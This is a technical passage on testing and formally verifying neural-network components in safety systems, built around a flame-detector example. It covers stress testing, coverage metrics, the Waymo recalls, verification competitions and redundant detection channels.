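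*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error margin that holds for a finite number of samples. Such margins are useful, but large weights widen them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a margin of 3.9 at 95 percent confidence for 1,000 samples with weights of up to 100. This is too wide to be informative, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

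### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge of the failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes it as a sequence of nested events, each fairly common given the one before, that ends in the failure itself. A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six steps of one in ten:

P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F₆ | F₅) = 0.1⁶

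The method needs a score for how close each run came to failure. For the flame network, this could be the score it assigns to "flame", where a low score means it nearly missed the flame. The developers first simulate 1,000 flames at random and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. The highest score among those 100 becomes the cut-off. They then make 900 new flames by slightly altering the 100, rejecting any alteration that raises the score above the cut-off. Another acceptance rule keeps the new flames in proportion to the operational profile. The developers keep the 100 lowest-scoring flames from the resulting 1,000 and repeat the process until the cut-off reaches the score at which the network outputs "no flame".

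Six rounds take 5,500 simulated flames. If the flames in each round were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take around 30,000 flames, compared with 10⁸ for random sampling. The actual number is higher than 30,000 because each new flame resembles the one it came from.

This method also produces a probability and examples. It can miss a failure region if scores stay high right up to its edge. For example, the network might give high scores to flames near a striped warning panel at every panel angle except one, where it misses them completely. The first round would discard nearly all the flames near the panel because their scores are high. Every later flame would descend from the low-sun flames, and the final probability would cover only those.

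*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests that involved practitioners, reports that some of them already use subset simulation or similar techniques at their companies. Their main reservation was that driving scenarios have a very large number of variables.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to a high reward. Here the actions are disturbances, and the reward is highest when plausible disturbances cause a failure.

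In Warner and colleagues' experiment, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at every time step the program adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. The reward has two parts:

- at each step: log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the error a
- at the end: 0 if the truck collides, or −α − c·d_min if it does not

The first part penalises improbable errors. The second uses d_min, the shortest distance between the vehicles during the run, to penalise a near miss less than a safe pass, so the program can improve its search before it has found any collision. The constants α and c set the weight given to a collision relative to plausibility.

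Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data. They started with 500 random error sequences, trained the model on the most dangerous 30 percent, used it to generate new sequences, and repeated the process.

| Method | Simulated runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
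| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6 percent is the success rate of the search and does not indicate how often the truck would crash. The last column shows that the diffusion model's collisions came from far more plausible errors. In trial runs of adaptive stress testing, 96 percent of runs ended in a collision when the penalty α was 10,000. When α was 500, 45 percent did, and the errors were more plausible. An engineer can therefore make the search look more or less successful by changing α.

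The diffusion model produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classed four of them as unavoidable rather than as planning faults, because no truck could have braked hard enough.

Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but doesn't estimate the probability of failure, and it tends to settle on one kind. Warner and colleagues observed this tendency in the truck experiment. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes it in falsification methods generally. Once the program has learned one reliable way to cause a collision, looking for another earns little additional reward. Adding a reward for failures unlike the earlier ones can help.

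The results also depend on p(a). Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. They used bell-shaped errors that grow with distance, with a typical size of 2 metres along the road at a range of 50 metres, and treated this as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. That is reasonable for the size of the errors, but adding the log-probabilities over the steps treats each error as independent of the last. A real sensor may put a vehicle 2 metres too far away for several seconds, which this model would treat as extremely improbable.

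### Optimising for the worst case

The last group of methods ignores probability and looks for the input on which the component does worst. With access to a network's weights, a program can calculate how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction and repeats the calculation:

x_new = x − s · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here f(x) is the score for "flame" and s is the step size. After some steps, the score may fall below the threshold, and the network then misses a flame it detected in the original image.

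*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a version that needs no labels. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until one of them gives a different output from the rest. To keep the images realistic, it allows only certain alterations, such as changing the overall brightness or adding small black patches that look like dirt on a lens. With three well-known image classifiers, nearly all of the 2,000 starting images could be altered to produce differing outputs.

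This is strong evidence that failures lie close to most images, but it doesn't show how often a camera would produce an image that causes one. A flame network could have such a failure close to every image in its test set and still have a miss rate of either one in a million or one in a hundred. DeepXplore warns against judging a test by the number of disagreements it finds, since tiny changes to one failing image produce many more with the same cause.

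Such a search can miss failures because it moves step by step from a starting image and may stop where every small change makes failure less likely, even though a much worse input exists elsewhere. Comparing networks also cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by only one image. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist, and a stronger conclusion requires a mathematical proof.

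For the flame detector, a search over the sun's height, the thickness of the steam and the position of the flame would probably be more useful than one over individual pixels. Technicians could recreate the resulting conditions with a burner, and weather records would give at least a rough idea of how often they occur.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Most of these searches run in a simulator, so they find the failures of a simulated system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, from false confidence, which arises when real failures do not happen in the simulator. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one aspect of the gap, such as both the sensor images and the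 safety outcome.

Both errors appear in Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The experiment used a small vehicle on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of it. It tested two driving systems, a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands and a modular system with separate parts for detecting obstacles from a depth sensor, planning and control. In the mixed-reality tests, the physical vehicle drove while a computer added virtual obstacles to its live sensor data.

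| System and course | Failures, physical vehicle | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The numbers are small, but the simulation was wrong in both directions, even about the same network. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the track. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulated sensor had made too easy. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Simulation may therefore be a poor way to test the flame detector,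 whose network is used only for perception.

Other recent comparisons of simulated and real trials are more encouraging, with some caveats. *RESET* (2026) reports trials of fixed control programs for robot arms, in which the team recreated the object layout from each physical trial in simulation. The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95 percent of 80 trials on one robot and 90 percent of 80 on another. But the first robot succeeded in 91 percent of its real trials, so a simulator that always predicted success would have agreed almost as often. The second robot succeeded in 76 percent, so its 90 percent agreement is better evidence that the simulator can predict real outcomes. A third robot, a humanoid, succeeded in 33 percent of real trials and 84 percent of simulated ones.

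Safety engineers need to know what share of real failures a simulator exposes, and how many of the failures found in simulation are real. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation exposed 67 percent of the real failures, but 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation drove the physical robot out of bounds. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six faults found in simulation, all in the conventional software of small drones, reappeared in flight.

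If the flame detector's developers use a real burner to recreate only the flames that the network missed in simulation, they will rule out the misses that don't occur in reality, but they won't learn whether the network misses real flames like those it detected in simulation. They also need to recreate a random sample of the detected flames.

### Branch coverage and neuron coverage

Since no search is certain to find every failure region, developers want to know how thoroughly they have searched. For hand-written software, a common measure is branch coverage, the share of the program's either/or decisions for which the tests have taken both routes. The pressure trip that closes a valve above 12 bar has one such decision. If the tests never exceed 12 bar, they never take the route that closes the valve, and the coverage figure shows this gap.

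A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Its decisions are encoded in the weights, so a single image can execute almost all the code. DeepXplore measured the share of code lines executed, a metric similar to branch coverage, and found that ten random inputs were enough to execute every line in all 15 networks tested.

DeepXplore therefore introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold:

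neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

The same ten inputs never covered more than 34 percent of the neurons, which made neuron coverage look far more demanding, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits, with small adjustments, covered every neuron.

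Neuron coverage is useful only if tests with higher coverage find more faults, and the evidence for this is poor. In DeepXplore's three trials on handwritten digits, adding coverage as a goal made the failing images more varied but reduced their number, in one trial from 871 to 776. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding given in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured neuron coverage and several refinements of it on many sets of test images, compared the results with the faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

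*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient, as in the pixel formula above. However, retraining a network on the failures from gradient searches did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found, so the two methods seem to find different defects.

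Neural Coverage, a newer measure proposed in 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that more testing can lower it. If two test images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors suggested ignoring images that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

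### Coverage of operating conditions

A measure based on operating conditions is easier to relate to the failure region. Suppose the engineers describe each fire by ten conditions, such as sun height, steam and flame size, with four levels each. That gives more than a million complete combinations, far too many to stage. But there are only 720 pairs of levels from two different conditions, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair.

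Pairwise coverage of this kind would expose many faults that need two conditions at once, but it is much less likely to expose a fault that needs three. Any three conditions have 64 combinations of levels, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. One test per pair may also be too few, because the network detects four out of five flames even against a low sun.

Input Domain Coverage, one of the methods in Kim and colleagues' overview, derives the list of conditions from data instead of having engineers write it. It trains a separate network to summarise each image as a few numbers and measures how many combinations of those numbers the tests include. According to the overview, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, whereas most neuron-based measures do not. However, it depends on the images from which it derives the conditions. If none of them shows a green flame, no combination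 of the numbers is likely to represent one.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

There is a simple way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of kinds of demand that have appeared exactly once among n demands, then:

P(the next demand is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose engineers sort records of 3,000 fires from many plants by condition, and 12 conditions appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that 12/3,000, or about 0.4 percent, of future fires will occur under conditions not in the records.

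If any one of the 3,000 recorded fires is removed, the remaining 2,999 include another of its kind in all but 12 cases. The next fire relates to the existing records in much the same way as a removed fire relates to the rest, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about 12 in 3,000.

The estimate assumes that the fires are independent and that future fires come from the same operational profile. If one fire were recorded ten times, its condition would wrongly be counted as seen ten times instead of once. If the plant changes its fuel, the old records can't be used to estimate how often new conditions will appear. With 12 conditions seen once and, say, 6 seen twice, statistical uncertainty also means that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 percent.

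The engineers must also choose the categories before they look at the data. If they record only whether a fire broke out by day or by night, neither category will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every distinct image as its own category, the estimate will be 100 percent. The categories should be about as fine as the differences that affect the network, but those differences are hard to judge for a learned component.

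The flame network may still detect a new kind of fire. If it detected all 12 of the one-off fires, that is some evidence that it can handle new kinds. The estimate matters most when developers stage their tests from a list of known conditions, because those tests would leave out 0.4 percent of real fires, twice the network's entire miss rate.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That autumn they began to drive past stopped school buses. US drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

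NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The older feature had not caused this before, and the fault occurred only when it was combined with the new predictions.

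Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions, but it knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so there was less than one citation per million miles. Earlier versions of the software had driven the 100 million miles before the release, so that mileage gave no protection against failures in the new version.

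The recall report does not explain why pre-release tests missed the fault. One likely reason is that a test of the new predictions would measure their accuracy, while existing tests of the yielding feature would have used the old predictions. A list of road conditions would surely have included "stopped school bus", but it would not have helped much because the trigger was a mistaken judgement inside the software that arose during only some of the stops.

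Waymo developed a correction, validated it and installed it in every car by 17 November, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's failure had a different trigger from the one in the recall, and testing its software with a simulated assistant who always answered correctly would not have exposed it.

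*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review the collection of data on different light patterns. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). Most of the incidents under review happened after the correction. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March.

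### Floods and closed lanes

Another Waymo recall began after an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022.

The trigger was deep water on a faster road, a rare combination of two conditions that are each easy to name. The cause field in the report is blank, so we can again only infer why testing missed it. The car recognised the hazard but then responded wrongly, so a test of floodwater detection alone would have recorded a pass. A flame detector could fail in the same way if its network recognised a flickering fire but its valve responded only after five positive frames in a row.

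Waymo had no final correction when it filed the report. In the meantime, it used weather information and changes to its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo similarly restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software. Removing a condition from the operational profile prevents the failures that depend on it, even before anyone understands them. A plant has less freedom to do this with a flame detector, because it cannot choose the conditions in which a fire starts.

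## Proving behaviour over a whole region of inputs

Unlike a search, a mathematical proof can show that a defined set of inputs contains no failures at all, because it covers every input in the set at once. The statement to prove has this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) has the property Y

Here f is the network. For the flame detector, X might be a range of images, and Y might be the condition that the "flame" score stays above the alarm threshold.

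A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lacks the property), or stops without an answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Engineers sometimes get no answer from an incomplete verifier, but an unsound one can report a dangerous network as safe.

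### A proof by hand

Many verifiers specialise in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). These are neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. A very small network might have two of them and a single input x between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose x is the brightness of a scene, y is the score for "flame", and the detector raises the alarm when y is at least 0.4. Engineers want to prove that y never falls below 0.4.

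The simplest method is to calculate a range for each neuron separately. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first neuron, max(0, 2x − 1), lies between 0 and 1. The second, max(0, 1 − x), also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they include the case where both neurons are zero at once. That case can't occur, since the first neuron is zero only when x is at most 0.5 and the second only when x is 1.

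The verifier can tighten the range by splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where 2x − 1 changes sign.

| Range of x | max(0, 2x − 1) | max(0, 1 − x) | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2x − 1 | 1 − x | x | 0.5 to 1 |

The network's output is a straight line on each half, so its highest and lowest values there are at the ends. The score is therefore between 0.5 and 1 for every x, including values that nobody would test.

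Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. If z lies between −1 and 1, two sloping lines enclose the neuron's output:

z/2 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives x − 0.5 ≤ max(0, 2x − 1) ≤ x. The other neuron's output is exactly 1 − x throughout the range. Adding the two cancels x and gives 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 or 1 would prove only that y is at least 0.

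In a large network, even the best lines usually leave some slack, which accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier also has to split the problem into cases. Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2×10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

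Good bounds keep the number of cases down in practice. The verifier need not split on a neuron if the bounds show that it is always on within a piece, and it can drop a piece once the bounds prove the property there. The verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives a manageable 32 pieces, but the number of pieces doubles with each input, so halving the range of every pixel is impractical for even a tiny image.

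### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft electronics. Katz and colleagues explain that 45 small networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

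Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough to rule out faults between the tested points. Their verifier, Reluplex, could prove statements about every input in a region because engineers can write the requirements as inequalities. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

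Another property set a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. This took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, which is a lot of computing for such small networks but a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

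Reluplex also found counterexamples. One confirmed a discrepancy between a network and the original table that had already been seen in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A verifier could not have detected that the property itself was wrong.

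Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In the 2026 competition described below, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. But correct advice at each moment does not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and concludes that the networks are unsafe. For the flame detector, the corresponding step would be to show both that the network recognises the flame and that the valve closes in time.

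### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 groups of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 groups.

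The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines splitting with sloping lines like those in the worked example, and searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. A deliberately simple tool that uses such lines but never splits produced 544 proofs.

The winner's 94 percent is somewhat inflated because almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. It solved all of those and 91 percent of the rest. Its results varied widely between tasks.

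| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, conventional networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

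A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for the largest network, perhaps partly because some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were much harder because they contain operations that are more difficult to bound than ReLUs, even though the ones tested were nearly 2,000 times smaller. On the traffic-sign problems, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

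Eight of the 13 tools also received at least one penalty, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processes them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. These totals don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, which matters to a safety engineer because a false proof hides a failure, while an invalid counterexample wastes time.

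Some false proofs may also have escaped notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. The problem setters had removed most cases with counterexamples, and warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have handled these networks better, but the organisers penalised it ten times on other tasks, and the competition provides no independent check of its 200 proofs.

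### Why "flame" is hard to specify

The ACAS Xu properties refer to distances, angles and speeds. A verifier for the flame network would need an equally exact definition of X, but "flame" has no written specification. Researchers therefore usually start from one labelled image, x*, and try to prove a property called local robustness:

if |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the network puts x in the same class as x*

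In the competition's transformer problems, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each of the 3,072 pixel values can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, but a person could hardly tell them apart. Steam in front of the flame would change thousands of pixels by many steps, and a low sun could turn part of the picture white, so the proof would not apply in either case.

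The operational profile shows how little such a proof contributes to the miss rate. If the proved regions contain a fraction c of the flames that the detector will meet, then:

p ≤ 1 − c

Proofs around 3,000 recorded flames would leave c practically at zero, because a future camera image will almost never match a recorded one to within one step at every pixel. The resulting limit on the miss rate would be close to 100 percent. Local robustness is still useful against deliberate pixel tampering and slight sensor noise. The engineers must also check that the network recognises the original flame, because if it misses that flame, the proof guarantees that it misses all the neighbouring images too.

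Using a larger ε helps only to a point. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, on small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, one network classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. These percentages do not carry over to flame detection, which is a different task, but a detector that is allowed to miss only a few flames in 1,000 cannot lose much accuracy.

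### Proofs over physical conditions

Engineers can instead define X by physical quantities. To check how the detector performs as dirt on the lens dims the image evenly, they can multiply a recorded flame image by a factor t that ranges from 0.7 to 1. The recorded pixels become fixed weights in an extra first layer, and t is the only input, as x was in the worked example.

Steam can be treated in a similar way by blending the flame image with an image of steam, s:

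x(t) = (1 − t)·x* + t·s

A proof over t covers every thickness of this one steam cloud in front of this one flame. Real steam drifts, and the fire behind it lights it, so the blend is only a rough model. The engineers would also have to repeat the proof for many clouds and flames, and could never include them all.

MetaRoom, a group of competition problems, uses another physical quantity, camera movement. Its networks recognise indoor objects from a slightly shifted or rotated viewpoint. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but each problem allows a shift of only about 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of about 0.00025 degrees in either direction. For a single scene, covering a one-centimetre shift with adjacent proofs would take 500 of them, covering a one-degree rotation would take 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take a million.

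### Proofs through image generators

An image generator, a network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic picture, can represent more complicated changes. Researchers feed its output into the network they want to verify and treat the two as one network, so the region X has a few dimensions instead of thousands.

Ladner and colleagues describe three groups of problems of this kind. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. The verifier has to show that the steering stays close to a simple linear formula. The winner proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. In another group, the generator slants handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight.

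The third group uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate should be close to the requested distance. The winner proved this in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. A counterexample could result from an error in either network, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

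A generator for the flame detector might take the sun's height, the thickness of the steam and the size of the flame as inputs. The engineers could then try to prove that the network detects every flame the generator can draw when these inputs stay within certain limits. Such a proof would be much closer to what the plant needs than one about small pixel changes.

However, the generator is also a learned component. If it draws a low sun without the glare that confuses the flame network, the proof can be correct while the detector misses real flames. Simulators have the same weakness. The engineers would need to compare the generator's pictures with photographs of real fires, especially under rare conditions, where they have the fewest photographs.

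### Rounding errors and proof certificates

Most verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but chips round their results. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives the right answer, so the order of operations matters. Chips that calculate in parallel may change the order from run to run, so even a frozen network can give slightly different scores for the same image.

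Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one, and they found this weakness in every verifier they tested. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that verifiers which ignore rounding cannot guarantee safety against malicious inputs or networks. Reluplex relied on rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness.

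A safety margin is the simplest remedy. In the worked example, the proved minimum is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.4, so a total rounding error below 0.1 could not cause a miss. Someone still has to prove that the error stays below 0.1 on the actual chip and software. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses evenly spaced numbers, as a promising option because its rounding error has a known bound.

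Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, as the competition's penalties suggest. It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check unless the verifier supplies a proof certificate, a record of the proof steps that a separate, simpler program can check. For the small network above, the certificate for the lower limit could be little more than the slope of ½. The checker would confirm that z/2 never exceeds max(0, z), add 1 − x and obtain 0.5. For a large network, the certificate would list every split and the bounds for each piece.

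Katz and colleagues proposed checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Ladner and colleagues still describe making them compulsory in the competition as a longer-term goal, although research on producing them is growing. These proofs would let engineers rely on a short checking program instead of a large verifier, but they would not show whether the property was badly chosen.

### What could be proved about the flame detector

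The flame detector contains some parts with exact requirements and others without, so proof and testing would each cover different parts of it.

| Part of the detector | What engineers could prove | What they would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Logic between network and valve | It sends the closing signal after the required number of positive frames, for every sequence of verdicts | Whether the valve closes |
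| Arithmetic on the processor | The rounding error stays below a limit | Whether the processor has developed a fault |
| Recorded flames with slight noise or dimming | The score stays above the threshold throughout the range | Whether the recordings resemble fires at the plant |
| Flames behind steam or against a low sun | At best, the network detects everything a generator can draw within set limits | Whether the generator's pictures match real conditions |
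| Flames from an unfamiliar fuel | Nothing, without a model of how they look | Whether the network detects them |

The logic is the best candidate for a proof because it is a short conventional program with a one-sentence requirement. Proofs about dimming would also be practical. Technicians could use them to find how dirty the lens may become before the network starts to miss particular recorded flames, which would help them decide how often to clean it.

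No proof in the table would establish the network's miss rate, which also depends on the operational profile. The engineers would still need the test with 2,995 flames, and proofs around recorded images would barely reduce that number. A simple second channel, such as a switch that closes the valve above a fixed temperature, would be much easier to prove correct because its rule is already a mathematical statement.

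## Backing a learned component with a second channel or a monitor

Showing that the flame network misses fewer than 1 flame in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test flames without a miss. If another device can also detect the fire, the plant can reach the same level of protection with a much weaker claim about the network. Engineers have three main ways to arrange this.

The most direct way to back up a learned fire detector is to install a conventional one in parallel. Either device can close the valve, so the valve stays open only if both miss the fire. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement.

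A runtime monitor checks whether the network's input or output looks trustworthy. If it does not, the monitor closes the valve without waiting for the network.

In the most cautious arrangement, the conventional detector meets the safety requirement by itself. The network can also close the valve but can never keep it open, so it can only add protection.

If all the devices close the same valve, a seized valve defeats them all. If the valve accounts for half of the example's hardware failures, it contributes 0.0022 to the PFD, slightly more than the network's misses do. Only a second valve would reduce that contribution. The calculations below therefore cover only whether the equipment recognises the fire.

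### The probability that both channels miss

Suppose the network misses a fraction p_A of fires and the conventional detector misses a fraction p_B. The probability that both miss the same fire is:

P(both miss) = p_A · p_B + Cov(A, B)

For each fire, A is 1 if the network misses it and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the conventional detector. The covariance measures how much more the two sets of misses overlap than they would by chance. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a more general version based on how difficult each demand is for each kind of design.

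The network misses 2×10⁻³ of fires. If the conventional detector misses 10⁻² of fires and their misses are independent, together they miss 2×10⁻⁵. But if the conventional detector also misses a fifth of the fires the network misses, together they miss 2×10⁻³ × 0.2 = 4×10⁻⁴, 20 times as many.

| Share of the network's misses that the other detector also misses | Covariance | Fires that both miss |
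|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2×10⁻⁵ | None |
| 1% (independent) | 0 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 3.8×10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2,500 |
| 100% | 1.98×10⁻³ | 1 in 500 |

The overlap can arise even if neither device affects the other. Suppose the conventional detector is an infrared sensor beside the camera, and a low sun makes each device miss one fire in five. If 1 percent of fires start against a low sun and the devices fail independently on those fires, both devices miss the same 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4×10⁻⁴ of all fires.

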